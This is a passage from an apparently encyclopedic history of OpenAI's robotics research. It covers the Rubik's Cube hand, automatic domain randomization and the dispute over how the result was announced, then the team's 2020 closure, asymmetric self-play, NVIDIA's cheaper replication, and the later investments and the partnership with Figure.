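The physical hand also got more rubber on its fingertips, and better tensioners made its finger tendons last five to ten times as long.

### Two ways to read the cube

The policy needed the cube's position and orientation, as with the block, and also the angle of each of the six faces. Cameras supplied the position and orientation in every trial. The researchers used two different cubes to get the face angles.

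One was a Giiker cube, a commercial toy with built-in sensors that report its state over Bluetooth. The original registers only complete quarter turns, so the researchers replaced its insides with parts that could measure the angles of the faces to within about 5 degrees. In their own checks, the average error was 5.9 degrees. They used this cube for most experiments so that errors in vision would not add to errors in control.

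The other was an ordinary cube with one corner cut out of each center sticker. A plain center sticker looks the same after a quarter turn, so a single picture can't show how far its face has turned in total. The cut corners made the angle visible, but the fingers and palm still hid much of the cube, and a neural network that estimated all six angles directly did badly. The researchers instead had the network identify which pair of opposite faces was out of line, measure how far each was from the nearest straight position, and read the full angle of the top face, which the fingers rarely cover. A separate program combined these readings over time and corrected its record of a face whenever that face came to the top.

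The best version of this network misjudged the angle of the top face by 13.8 degrees on average and the cube's orientation by 7.5 degrees on real images. Like the vision network used for the block, it had trained only on randomized artificial images. Without the randomization, the orientation error on real images was 129 degrees, about what random guessing would give.

Both setups still relied on the motion-capture cage to locate the fingertips.

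### Automatic domain randomization

For the block, the researchers had set the range of each randomized property manually, and finding ranges that worked had taken months of trial and error. If a range is too narrow, the policy fails on the real hand, and if it is too wide, the policy may never learn the task. *Automatic domain randomization* (ADR) widens the ranges during training as the policy improves.

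1. Every property has a lower and an upper limit. At the start, both limits equal the value calibrated on the real hand, so nothing varies.
2. In about half of the attempts, the program draws every property at random from its current range, and the policy trains as usual.
3. In the other half, the program picks one property and sets it exactly at one of its two limits. It draws the others at random, and records how many targets in a row the policy reaches. The policy trains on these attempts as well.
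4. Once a limit has 240 such results, the program averages them. If the average is 20 or more, the limit moves outward by 0.02. If it is 10 or less, the limit moves inward by 0.02. Otherwise the limit stays where it is. The program then discards the 240 results and starts collecting again.

The program applies the step of 0.02 to an internal number, λ, which a formula converts into a physical quantity. For the size of the cube, the formula is

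size = 5.7 cm × e^(0.15λ)

so λ = 0 gives the normal cube. Suppose the upper limit has reached λ = 0.50, which makes the largest cube 6.14 centimeters wide. The policy makes 240 attempts with a cube of exactly that size, while friction, gravity and everything else vary within their own ranges. If it reaches 23 targets on average, the limit moves to 0.52 and the largest cube grows to 6.16 centimeters. If it reaches 14, nothing changes. If it reaches only 8, the limit drops back to 0.48, or 6.13 centimeters. A limit can also retreat because of changes elsewhere. If the fingers have become more slippery in the meantime, a large cube may be too hard for a while.

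By the end of training, the cube's width varied from 4.9 to 6.6 centimeters, which corresponds to λ between about −1 and 1. At 0.02 a step, each limit must have moved outward at least 50 times, which takes at least 12,000 test attempts. In 2018 the researchers varied the block's size by only 5 percent in either direction. ADR varied the cube's size by about 15 percent, and gravity from 6 to 14 meters per second squared (the normal value is 9.8).

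To measure how much the simulator varies overall, Akkaya and colleagues used the *ADR entropy*. If each of *d* properties has a lower limit *L* and an upper limit *H*, then

entropy = (1/*d*) × the sum of ln(*H* − *L*) over all properties

in units of nats per dimension (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit). A range of width 2, like the one for the cube's size, contributes ln 2, or 0.69. A range of width 0.5 contributes −0.69, so a simulator with just these two properties would have an entropy of 0. The entropy can be negative, and it rises as the ranges widen. For the best cube policy it was 0.479, and for the policy with manually chosen ranges it was at most −0.569. The difference means that the typical range was at least 2.8 times as wide under ADR.

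However, the widths are in units of λ, and people chose the formulas for them, including the 0.15 for size. People also decided which properties to vary. ADR can adjust only what an engineer has already built into the simulator, although OpenAI claimed that it removes the need for domain knowledge.

To partly compensate for effects that nobody had thought of, the researchers created a small neural network with random weights at the start of each attempt. It interfered by mixing its own commands into the policy's and pushing on the pieces of the cube. They had also tried training such a network to be a skilled opponent, but the random networks prepared the policy better for unfamiliar simulations. The researchers attributed this to the greater variety of the random networks' interference.

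### ADR on the block

The clearest evidence for ADR comes from the earlier block-turning task. The researchers tested each policy ten times on the real hand, again counting consecutive rotations up to 50.

| Policy | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, as tested in 2018 | 18.8 | 13 |
| The same policy on the modified hand in 2019 | 4.0 | 2 |
| New policy, manual ranges, about two weeks of training | 2.7 | 1 |
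| New policy, ADR, about two weeks of training | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| New policy, ADR, longer training on more machines | 32.0 | 42 |

OpenAI emphasized that ADR had roughly doubled the 2018 result, but that comparison also includes the effects of more training and a different hand. The two policies that trained for two weeks differed only in how their randomization ranges were set, and the mean result on the real hand was 2.7 with manually set ranges and 13.3 with ADR. The two performed about equally well in simulation, so ADR's advantage was in transfer to the real hand.

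The most telling result may be in the second row, where the policy that had made Dactyl famous lost most of its skill after modifications meant to improve the hand. The manual ranges had suited one hand in one condition, and nobody had retuned them. ADR worked on the modified hand without such tuning.

Starting with narrow ranges also sped up training. In a separate comparison, the researchers trained policies from scratch with the ranges fixed at widths that ADR had reached earlier. The wider the fixed ranges, the more slowly the policies learned, and all of them learned more slowly than a policy whose ranges grew during training.

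### Thirteen thousand years

For the cube, OpenAI ran 920 machines with 32 processor cores each, along with 64 graphics processors, for several months. The policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience, compared with 100 for the original block policy.

The researchers kept improving the simulator, the ADR algorithm and the network during training. Starting over would have lost them weeks or months of progress, so whenever they redesigned the network, they first trained the new one to imitate the old one and then continued from there. The 13,000 years therefore cover the policy's whole development, and training it again with the final design might take much less.

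### What the real hand managed

For the trials, the researchers drew one scramble at random with the World Cube Association's software and used it every time. It had 43 steps, made up of 26 rotations and 17 flips. The hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it, because a person can set up a solved cube quickly and without mistakes. Akkaya and colleagues argued that this is as hard as solving a scrambled cube. That must be true of the physical manipulation, since the policy receives one step at a time and the pattern of colors makes no difference to it. OpenAI also published an uncut video of the hand solving a scrambled cube.

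A trial ended when the hand dropped the cube, spent 128 seconds on a step without completing it, or reached 50 steps. The researchers counted 22 steps as half the scramble.

| Policy | Source of face angles | Mean steps | Best trial | Half scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual ranges, two weeks | Sensors in cube | 1.8 | 4 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ADR, two weeks | Sensors in cube | 3.8 | 8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
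| ADR, months, second-best policy | Sensors in cube | 17.8 | 44 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| ADR, months, best policy | Sensors in cube | 26.8 | 50 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| ADR, months, best policy | Cameras only | 12.8 | 31 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The best policy's ten trials ended after 50, 50, 42, 24, 22, 22, 21, 19, 13 and 5 steps. The trial that ended after 42 steps was one step short of the full scramble, the two that ended after 22 just reached the halfway mark, and the one that ended after 21 missed it by one step. The success rates OpenAI announced, 60 percent for half the scramble and 20 percent for all of it, are therefore very rough. Two successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate from about 3 to 56 percent.

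The success rate per step is a steadier measure. Over the ten trials, the hand completed 268 steps and failed eight times, a success rate of 97 percent. At that rate, it would complete 43 steps in a row a little more than a quarter of the time. To do so nine times out of ten, it would have to fail only about once in 400 steps. At its average speed, the hand needed about seven minutes for the whole scramble.

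These trials provide less evidence about ADR than the block trials. With equal training, the policy with ADR averaged 3.8 steps and the one with manual ranges 1.8, a difference that could be due to chance. The large improvement came from policies that trained for months on more machines, and OpenAI did not train a policy with manual ranges to the same extent. The two long-trained policies also had almost the same entropy, 0.467 and 0.479, so wider ranges can hardly account for the difference between 17.8 and 26.8 steps.

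### The glove and the giraffe

In its announcement, OpenAI also highlighted tests in which researchers interfered with the hand while it worked on the cube. They put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together, covered the hand and the cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The hand still completed several rotations and flips in each test.

Akkaya and colleagues said they had not quantified these tests, but OpenAI wrote that the hand could perform "most flips and face rotations" under every disturbance, though not at peak performance. Without counts, readers can't tell how much the glove impaired the hand's performance.

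The disturbances also varied in how new they were to the policy. No simulation contained a giraffe, but random forces had pushed on the simulated cube throughout training, and the friction of the fingers had varied widely. These conditions resemble a poke or a glove. Tied fingers are a harder test because they take away movements that the policy normally uses.

### Does the memory adapt?

Like the 2018 policy, the cube policy used an LSTM as its memory. Akkaya and colleagues suspected that training on an ever-wider range of simulations forces such a network to adapt during an attempt, because it can't memorize a separate solution for every combination of friction, size and delay. They called this "emergent meta-learning", which they defined narrowly as learning about the physics of the current environment. They noted that engineers also call it online system identification.

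To test the idea, the researchers ran 10,000 simulated trials of 50 flips each. The first flip was the slowest, and after several more the average time per flip settled at about 4 seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds less than the first. This speedup alone is weak evidence for the idea, because the cube starts each trial in a random position and may be in a better one later. The researchers therefore interfered with the trials after the 10th and 30th flips, in three versions of the experiment.

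In one version, they erased only the LSTM's internal state. The next flip took longer, and the following ones sped up again. In another, they kept the memory but drew new values for the physics, so what the policy had learned was now wrong. Flips slowed down in the same way, and the hand failed more often than after its memory was erased, presumably because it was making movements that suited the old physics.

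In the last version of the test, OpenAI disabled a random joint partway through each trial. Failures jumped, then gradually became rarer. The policy never did quite as well as in trials where the joint had been broken from the beginning, perhaps because its memory still contained what it had inferred before the change.

The timings are good evidence of adaptation because the researchers included only trials that reached all 50 flips. Otherwise, the difficult simulations would have dropped out early, and the average would have improved even without adaptation. The failure rates don't control for this dropout, so they would appear to fall over time even for a policy that never adapted.

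For a second line of evidence, the researchers repeated their 2018 test of predicting from the LSTM's internal state whether the object was large or small. The predictions were no better than chance at the start of an attempt, but more than 80 percent were correct within seconds. For the cube's mass, only 50 to 60 percent were correct. The policy for the plain block stored more information about mass, probably because it tossed the block to turn it, while the cube policy moved slowly to keep the faces aligned.

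They also compared four versions of the block policy from successive stages of ADR. As the entropy rose, guesses about size rose from 68 to 83 percent accuracy. The later versions had also trained longer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wider ranges.

Guesses like these show that the information is present, and erasing the memory shows that the policy relies on what it has stored. Together they are convincing evidence that the policy adapts, at least in simulation. The only evidence from the real hand is observations consistent with adaptation. The hand tended to drop the cube early in a trial, before the policy could have gathered much information, and also after struggling with one face for a long time. The researchers suggested that after such a long struggle, the memory had lost the information needed for a flip.

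### The dispute

In the newsletter *Normcore Tech*, Boykis admitted retweeting OpenAI's news after a two-second glance. On October 19, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus posted a comparison of what OpenAI had written with what it had done, and called the announcement misleading. Wiltz (2019) recounts in *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* that Marcus considered the work itself impressive and suggested "manipulating a Rubik's cube using reinforcement learning" as a better title.

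Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that he was saddened by "all the bad faith criticism". Marcus answered that the criticism was "facts". The Next Web's *Why a robot that can solve Rubik’s Cube one-handed has the AI* includes these posts and one by Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University, who found the research interesting but objected to spreading it through "weapons-grade press releases".

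Marcus's main complaint was that a conventional algorithm had solved the puzzle. This was true, and OpenAI had disclosed it. The announcement names Kociemba's algorithm in the text and in a footnote, and Akkaya and colleagues wrote that they were working on sensing and control. Using an algorithm to find the solution was sensible, since computers had long been able to do so. Wiltz mentions a purpose-built MIT machine that solved a cube in 0.38 seconds.

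But the first sentence of the announcement was that OpenAI had trained "a pair of neural networks to solve the Rubik's Cube", and the explanation came several paragraphs later. The Washington Post's headline described the hand as learning to solve the cube "on its Own – Just Like A Human". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chairman, said that the company was asking outlets to correct such mistakes. Even Wiltz, in an article about the dispute, wrote that OpenAI had taught an AI "the rules and methods of solving a cube". The title on its own was defensible, since the hand did bring a scrambled cube to its solved state, but the opening sentence wrongly credited the networks with the part they had not learned.

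Marcus was right that the 20 percent success rate was low, though OpenAI had published the figure prominently. The bigger problem was the wording of the announcement, which gave a success rate of 60 percent, and "only 20% of the time" for a "maximally difficult" scramble. Both figures came from an ordinary competition scramble, drawn at random. The hand completed it 20 percent of the time and completed half of it 60 percent of the time. Irpan took the announcement to mean 60 percent for average scrambles and 20 percent for the hardest possible ones.

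OpenAI had some basis for its wording. No position of the cube needs more than 26 quarter turns, and only about three need that many, so an efficient solver would usually give the hand fewer steps than it had in the trials. The success rate for a typical cube is probably between the two figures.

Marcus's strongest criticism concerned the sensors. Both percentages in the announcement came from trials with the sensor-equipped Giiker cube, but OpenAI did not say so where it gave them. Further down, it listed the cube in a table of prototypes, which it described as stepping stones toward a regular cube. It added in a footnote that the only modification had been to cut a small piece out of each center sticker. That was true of the cube used in the camera-only trials, but a reader could easily have thought it applied to the cube used for the headline results. OpenAI gave no success rate for cameras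 alone in the announcement.

Wojciech Zaremba, who led the robotics team, replied that OpenAI also had results without sensors, which were weaker but should improve with better vision. When Marcus wrote that the success rate for a fully scrambled cube without sensors was zero, Zaremba answered, "Not true Gary." The paper's table lists no successes in ten trials, with a best run of 31 steps out of 43. Zaremba may have had other attempts in mind, and ten failures don't prove that the true rate was zero, but the published evidence supported Marcus.

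The sensors matter for the claim that the system was a step toward robots that work outside the laboratory, where objects don't have built-in sensors to track their state. They don't undermine the result about finger control, because the physical task was the same with either cube.

Marcus also objected that the hand had not shown its skill on other objects, while OpenAI described such dexterity as a foundation for general-purpose robots. TechTalks' *Reinforcement learning helped robots solve Rubik’s Cube* (2019) made a similar point about the remark that children need several years to become dexterous enough for the cube. People already have many hand skills when they take up the cube and can soon learn another, it said, but it was unclear how long the robot would need to learn to roll a pair of meditation balls.

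A few weeks before OpenAI published its cube result, four researchers at Google had shown a Shadow Hand rotating two Baoding balls in its palm after a few hours of practice on the real machine. Their method learned to predict how the balls would move and used those predictions to plan the hand's movements. This was probably easier than manipulating the cube, but it suggested that months of simulated training might not be the only way forward.

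OpenAI's best evidence of generality was that ADR had worked for two tasks and for both control and vision. But each task needed its own simulation and training, and the cube had occupied a team of 18 people. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) makes a general argument for combining neural networks with explicit knowledge, and describes narrow systems as those that need extensive retraining for even modestly different circumstances. By that standard, the project had made real progress with changes in physics but almost none with changes of task.

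When roboticists later cited the work, they described it much as Marcus had asked. *Benchmarking Robot Manipulation with the Rubik's Cube* (2022) describes it as a test of in-hand dexterity and mentions the sensors in the cube and the 20 percent success rate.

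## The first team is wound down (2020–2021)

In October 2020, a year after presenting the hand that solved the Rubik's Cube, OpenAI decided to stop its robotics research but made no public announcement. The news came out on June 3, 2021, when Wojciech Zaremba, the cofounder who had led the team, told Lukas Biewald (2021), host of the podcast Gradient Dissent, that he had disbanded it. The press did not report the remark, made in the episode *What could make AI conscious?*, until July.

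### Why sources give different years

On the podcast, Zaremba said only that the change was recent. The October date comes from a statement OpenAI sent to the news site VentureBeat in July 2021, which said the company had made the decision "last October". Writers who relied on the podcast alone tend to place the closure in 2021. Oitzman (2021), in *OpenAI abandons robotics research*, wrote on July 20 that OpenAI had "recently disbanded" the team. Analytics India Magazine's *Why Did OpenAI Disband Its Robotics Team?* mentions only that Zaremba had spoken "last month". *Bye Bye Bots*, in the DeepLearning.AI newsletter, gives the right month but attributes it to Zaremba.

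The team's last major paper adds to the confusion because it came out in January 2021, three months after the decision. In it, the team described the paper as the work of "the entire OpenAI Robotics team" and wrote that they planned to move on to physical robots.

### One robot sets problems for another

Critics of the Rubik's Cube hand had pointed out that it could do only one thing. For the team's last project, described in *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*, Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues (2021) wanted a single policy that could carry out any task a person might request in a given setting. The setting was a simulated table with a robot arm and a two-fingered gripper, and the policy had to reproduce whatever arrangement of objects it was given as a target.

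Such a policy needs a huge variety of practice targets. Random positions on the table would almost never include a tower or a block held in the air, and inventing targets by hand is slow. The researchers therefore trained a second policy, called Alice, to invent targets for the first, called Bob. They took the idea from *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2018).

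1. The program scatters objects on a table and gives Alice and Bob identical copies of the scene.
2. Alice moves the arm for a fixed number of steps, 100 in the experiments with blocks. The arrangement at the end becomes the target.
3. Bob starts from the same scene as Alice and tries to reach the target. Every object has to come within 4 centimeters and 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of its place.
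4. They take turns until Alice has set five targets. If Bob fails once, all of Bob's remaining turns count as failures.

Alice earns 1 point for a valid target and 5 more if Bob fails to match it. A target is valid if at least one object has moved and none has fallen off the table. Bob earns 1 point for each object in place and 5 more for completing the arrangement. If Alice stacks two blocks and Bob can't copy the tower, Alice earns 6 points. Once Bob can copy it, Bob earns 7 and Alice only 1, so Alice needs a harder target to earn 6 again. The targets get harder as Bob improves, much as the ranges in automatic domain randomization (ADR) widen.

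Each target is also known to be possible, because Alice has just reached it, and the program has recorded Alice's movements. When Bob fails, the algorithm trains Bob to copy the recording. This is imitation learning without a human demonstrator. It also resembles hindsight replay, since Alice may have reached the arrangement by accident. The algorithm ignores recordings of targets that Bob reached anyway, because Alice's route may have been clumsy. It limits how far each update can push Bob toward Alice's movements, using the same kind of clipping as PPO.

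Plappert and colleagues tested the idea on pushing, flipping, lifting and stacking one or two blocks. Policies that trained directly on a mixture of these tasks learned nothing. The researchers then tried training in stages, for example by starting with targets close to the blocks and moving them farther away. Even with all the stages combined, the policies never learned to lift or stack. Bob learned all four skills without training on any of the test tasks.

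The main advantage of the game was probably that every problem came with a solution Bob could copy. The policies in the staged lessons had no recordings to copy, and when the researchers stopped Bob from copying Alice's, Bob failed every test task too. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that Alice was a better teacher than the staged lessons.

For the full experiment, they used up to ten objects of many shapes and 256 graphics processors per policy, four times as many as for the Rubik's Cube. They then gave Bob new tasks with new objects and ran 100 trials of each.

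| Task | Number of objects | Success rate (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Push blocks into place | 1, 3, 5, 8 | 100, 99, 97, 96 |
| Lift one block, push any others into place | 1, 3 | 100, 99 |
| Stack blocks | 2, 3, 4 | 100, 66, 0 |
| Push household objects into place | 1, 3, 5, 8 | 98, 93, 84, 47 |
| Lift one household object, push any others into place | 1, 3 | 82, 64 |
| Set a table | 5 | 100 |
| Complete a tangram puzzle | 7 | 99 |
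| Stand dominoes in a curve | 5 | 96 |
| Place chess pieces beside a board | 4 | 94 |
| Trap two balls between cylinders | 6 | 28 |
| Build a rainbow from curved pieces | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 76, 52, 23, 19, 9 |

No earlier OpenAI robot policy had nearly this range. Bob did well when the order of movements hardly mattered, but badly with tall towers, rolling balls and curved pieces that had to fit together.

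But Bob worked only in simulation. Besides camera images, the policy received the exact position and speed of every object and a signal for whether the gripper was touching it. A real robot would have to estimate these. Training also required a simulator, because Bob had to start from exactly the same scene as Alice. When OpenAI stopped, it had one policy that could do a single difficult task on a real hand and another that could do many easier tasks on a simulated table, but it had not yet tried to combine the two.

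### Zaremba's reasons

Zaremba began by observing that OpenAI's methods worked extremely well wherever it had plenty of data. He said many fields were rich in data, but a lack of it in robotics was holding the team back.

A physical robot produces data slowly and wears out with use. Peter Welinder, another member of the team, recalled in Gradient Dissent's *Peter Welinder Deep Reinforcement Learning and Robotics* that the makers of the Shadow Hand watched OpenAI's experiments "in horror". The makers ran the hand for five minutes at a time, while OpenAI ran it all day.

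Meanwhile, language models had shown how much a model could learn from a large supply of data. OpenAI had introduced GPT-3 in 2020, a few months before it gave up on robots. GPT-3 learned by *pretraining*, which meant predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text. Nobody has to label the text or design a reward, because the correct next word is already in the text. A model trained this way can attempt many tasks it was never specifically trained for, such as translating or answering questions.

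The robotics team had expected to get very far with reinforcement learning on data it generated itself. Zaremba now believed that pretraining provided "100X cheaper IQ points" and that other techniques could then build on it. Robotics had no equivalent of next-word prediction. OpenAI's aim was *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), an AI that can learn any task a human can, and robotics had become the slower way to reach it. Zaremba found the decision hard and still believed in the team's approach. He said OpenAI would probably have continued if it had been a robotics company.

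The factor of 100 is a figure of speech, because there is no common scale for comparing the cost of a model that writes text with the cost of a hand that turns a block. The argument makes sense only for a company that values general intelligence more than dexterity. For such a company it was strong in 2020, because GPT-3 could already do many different things and the hand could do only one.

OpenAI gave VentureBeat a slightly different reason. The company said that approaches such as reinforcement learning from human feedback led to faster progress in its reinforcement learning research. In this method, people judge a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. OpenAI had taken up robots partly to test general learning algorithms, and it could now test even reinforcement learning on language.

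VentureBeat suggested that money also mattered. Microsoft was investing $1 billion in OpenAI and had taken an exclusive license to GPT-3 in late 2020. More than 300 apps used GPT-3 by the time the closure became public, and the robot hand had never been meant as a product. Neither Zaremba nor OpenAI gave money as a reason, but a financial motive would fit the timing and what the staff did next. The Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Wojciech Zaremba*, recorded in 2021, presents the former head of robotics as the head of OpenAI's language and code-generation teams.

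### Which data was missing

The cube policy had practiced for 13,000 simulated years, and OpenAI could have generated as many more as it was willing to pay for, so a shortage of data seems an odd explanation for the closure. OpenAI had trained its hand policies in simulation and never had a fleet of robots collecting data for them, yet *Bye Bye Bots* takes the closure as a sign that even a fleet can't generate enough data.

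The training data lacked variety. All 13,000 years of simulated experience involved one hand and one cube, and another 13,000 would have taught the policy little about anything else. GPT-3's training text covered almost everything people write about, and OpenAI didn't have to create that variety itself, but a simulator contains only what engineers have put into it. Self-play removed the need to write the tasks, but Alice could only rearrange the objects on the table. More computing would have produced more arrangements, but not new kinds of objects such as zippers or frying pans.

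Handa and colleagues, who repeated the block experiment at NVIDIA in 2022, warned that many real tasks, such as cooking a meal, are hard to simulate, write a reward for, or judge. OpenAI lacked a broad record of physical tasks that a model could learn from without a new simulation and reward for each one.

General knowledge from other sources can make up for part of this. Bob McGrew, who worked on the hand and later headed OpenAI's research, says in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that language models and strong vision networks now give robots a head start on generic tasks. His team had spent years on one specific problem.

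In 2021 Zaremba saw two ways to return to robotics. One was to build video models as powerful as the text models of the time, but these would need orders of magnitude more computing and might be too large to control a robot in real time. The other was to collect much more data from robots. He said that at a robotics company he would hire many people to operate robots, record a million examples, and train a model on them. He thought researchers were too excited about reinforcement learning and neglected learning from examples.

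If each example took 30 seconds, a million would take about 8,300 hours, or two weeks of full-time work for a hundred people with a hundred robots. Resetting the scenes and repairing the robots would probably multiply that several times, but it would still have been feasible for a company with a billion-dollar investor. Nobody knew in 2020 whether a million examples would be enough, but OpenAI could have bought at least some of the data it lacked. It chose to put its money and staff into language instead.

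### The same task for a fraction of the computing

NVIDIA's experiment also helps show whether OpenAI's method had reached its limit. Handa and colleagues combined ADR with a memory network, as OpenAI had in 2019, but they used a cheaper hand and trained their best policies for only two and a half days.

The saving came mainly from the simulator. OpenAI had simulated its robot hands on ordinary processors, while NVIDIA's Isaac Gym simulates thousands of hands at once on each graphics processor. In one training run, eight graphics processors generated about 1.3 years of experience per hour, compared with about two years per hour for OpenAI's 384 machines in 2018.

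| Policy | Tracking | Training | Mean rotations | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ADR, 2019 | Motion capture | About two weeks, 400 machines and 32 graphics processors | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| OpenAI, ADR, longest training, 2019 | Motion capture | Several months | 32.0 | 42 |
| NVIDIA, ADR, 2022 | Three cameras | 2.5 days, 8 graphics processors | 23.1 | 20.5 |

The NVIDIA figures come from the ten trials with the best median, and count no trial beyond 50 rotations, to match OpenAI's limit.

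Handa and colleagues estimated the cost of their training at $977, compared with $215,685 for OpenAI's two-week run. The true difference was probably smaller, because they used list prices for cloud computing. By the same method they put OpenAI's 2018 training at $14,280, although the Associated Press had reported that OpenAI paid $3,500. If the $215,685 estimate is too high by the same factor, NVIDIA's training was about 50 times cheaper, not 220. But the comparison leaves out the months of training behind OpenAI's best policy, which still has the best average in the table.

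There was also room for better results. The longest run on NVIDIA's hand went from 10 rotations in late March 2022 to 112 at the end of August, as the researchers widened the randomization, enlarged the networks, and added false position readings and then ADR. The hand improved even though its thumb was faulty in most of the trials. Luck plays a large part in the longest runs, so they are only a rough guide, but they show no sign that performance had reached a limit.

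Some old problems remained. A policy with manually chosen ranges averaged 35 rotations in simulation but no more than about 15 on the real hand. Policies that differed only in the random numbers used in training could perform quite differently on the real hand. The hand's cables sometimes burned, and the hand had to sit idle for a few hours after every 10 to 15 trials. This supports Zaremba's point about how little data a real robot produces.

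OpenAI therefore stopped well before the method had reached its limit at turning objects in a hand. Other researchers have kept working on the problem, and *DexHOT* (2026) cites both NVIDIA's work and a 2025 method for closing the reality gap in this task. NVIDIA reduced the computing power needed to train for a single block, but did not make it any easier to go from one task to the next. That difficulty was the obstacle to a general-purpose robot in 2020, and reducing the computing power needed for simulation would not have removed it alone.

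## Other companies' robots, then a new team (2023–2025)

OpenAI returned to robotics as an investor. Between March 2023 and November 2024, the company or its venture fund put money into three robotics startups, at least two of which used OpenAI's models in their robots. OpenAI also started a new robotics team in the spring of 2024. In an early job advertisement, it sought researchers to train models for "our partners' robots". By January 2025 it was also seeking engineers to design sensors, motors and gears for "our robots".

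### Three investments

On March 23, 2023, the Norwegian humanoid robot maker 1X announced that it had raised $23.5 million in a round led by the OpenAI Startup Fund (1X, 2023). Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, managed the fund. 1X already had EVE, a humanoid on wheels, and wanted to build a two-legged model called NEO. The Decoder dates the partnership between OpenAI and 1X to 2022. *OpenAI Revives Robotics Projects Following 2021 Shutdown* (Wodecki, 2024) reports that EVE used a modified version of ChatGPT to process and respond to commands.

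The next deal was much larger. On February 29, 2024, the Californian company Figure (2024) announced that it had raised $675 million from the OpenAI Startup Fund, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Jeff Bezos and others, at a valuation of $2.6 billion. Figure was 21 months old and had 80 employees. It also agreed with OpenAI to jointly develop AI models for humanoid robots. Peter Welinder, who had worked on OpenAI's robot hand and was now a vice president there, said that OpenAI had "always planned to come back to robotics".

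Physical Intelligence, in San Francisco, develops models meant to control any robot. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Physical Intelligence raises $400M* (2024) reports that the company raised $70 million in March 2024 and $400 million that November, at a valuation of about $2.4 billion. The company confirmed the $400 million to CNBC, and NBC New York's *Jeff Bezos and OpenAI invest in robot startup Physical Intelligence* lists OpenAI among the investors. In May, Forbes had already listed the company among the Startup Fund's investments, in an article quoted by OODA Loop.

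These sums are totals for the round, so OpenAI's share can't be determined from them. O'Brien (2024) noted in *OpenAI wants to implant its ChatGPT-style tech into humanoid robots* that the financial terms of the agreement with Figure are also unknown. Figure had no commercial product at the time, and some investors doubted that humanoids would be profitable soon. Whitney Rockley, whose venture firm invests only in other kinds of robots, told O'Brien that it would take "decades upon decades".

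Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had explained the renewed interest on a podcast with Bill Gates in early 2024. OpenAI "started robots too early", Altman said, and "bad simulators and breaking tendons" had distracted it from its other work. It had realized that it first needed "intelligence and cognition", which it could later adapt to physical machines. Zaremba had blamed a lack of data for the first team's closure, but both accounts put language models first and robots later. The deal with Figure fits this order, since OpenAI could contribute the intelligence it now had and leave the hardware problems to Figure.

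### Who did what in the Figure 01 video

Two weeks after the deal, on March 13, 2024, Figure released a video in which its Figure 01 robot talked with Corey Lynch, a company engineer. The robot described what it saw, including a red apple on a plate, and handed over the apple. It said the apple was the only edible item it could offer from the table.

In a post that Arab News Japan (2024) quotes, Figure credited OpenAI's models with "high-level visual and language intelligence" and its own networks with the "fast, low-level, dexterous robot actions".

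OpenAI supplied a *multimodal* model, one that handles images as well as text. The model received pictures from the robot's cameras and speech from its microphones, and used these and the conversation so far to compose the robot's spoken replies. According to Marketing AI Institute's summary of a thread by Lynch, the model also selected which of the robot's learned behaviors to run.

Figure's own neural networks, not OpenAI's model, then carried out that behavior. According to the company's description in TechRadar's *Forget Sora, this is the AI video that will blow your mind*, the networks took in camera images 10 times a second and issued commands 200 times a second. Each command was a set of 24 numbers for the wrist positions and finger joint angles.

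This reversed OpenAI's role in the Rubik's Cube project, where its networks had moved the fingers and existing software had chosen the steps. By 2024, language models were also good enough that a person could ask the robot for something in words. In OpenAI's 2017 block-stacking experiments, a person had to demonstrate the task.

OpenAI's model could choose only among behaviors that Figure had already trained. If Lynch had asked the robot to peel the apple, the model could presumably have explained how, but the robot could not have done it without a policy for peeling. Figure now faced the problem that had stopped OpenAI's first team, which was how to get from one physical task to the next.

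Figure's founder and chief executive, Brett Adcock, confirmed that nobody had controlled the robot remotely and that the video ran at actual speed. That rules out two common ways of making a robot look better than it is, but it doesn't show how often the robot failed or how it would have done with other objects. New Atlas' *GPT-enhanced humanoid speaks and reasons as it works* called the result remarkable for a partnership less than two weeks old. The speed is less surprising given that the two weeks count only from the announcement and that Figure's own networks produced the hand movements.

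### Figure leaves

On February 4, 2025, Adcock announced that Figure was ending the agreement, a little over 11 months after signing it. He said Figure had made a "major breakthrough" in its own AI and would show "something no one has ever seen on a humanoid" within 30 days.

Adcock told TechCrunch that a company has to "vertically integrate robot AI", meaning that it has to develop the robot and its AI together. He argued that Figure could not outsource its AI any more than its hardware. Lifeboat Foundation's *Figure drops OpenAI in favor of in-house models* reproduces his remarks.

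Two days after the announcement, Adcock was blunter about the value of OpenAI's contribution. The Decoder's *Robotics startup Figure AI drops OpenAI because LLMs are getting smarter* (2025) quotes him as saying that large language models were "getting smarter yet more commoditized" and had become "the smallest piece of the puzzle". The harder part, in his view, was designing models that could control a robot at high speed. He thought several suppliers could now provide the intelligence, but control of the body was scarce. Altman held almost the opposite view, that intelligence had to come first and the body could follow.

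Soon afterwards Figure presented its replacement, a vision-language-action model that controls a humanoid's whole upper body. *Helix* describes two linked networks. The larger one, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), was trained on internet data to interpret images and language. Seven to nine times a second, it turns the camera image and the spoken or written request into a list of numbers representing what the robot should do. The smaller network, with 80 million parameters, combines the latest list with its own visual input and sends commands 200 times a second. The split is meant to combine the larger network's broad knowledge with the smaller one's speed.

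This resembles the 2024 arrangement, in which OpenAI's model picked a behavior and a separate network carried it out. But Figure trained Helix's two networks together, so when the hands moved wrongly, training adjusted the large network as well as the small one. Helix also doesn't choose from a fixed set of behaviors. When asked to pick up "the desert item", the robot chose a toy cactus.

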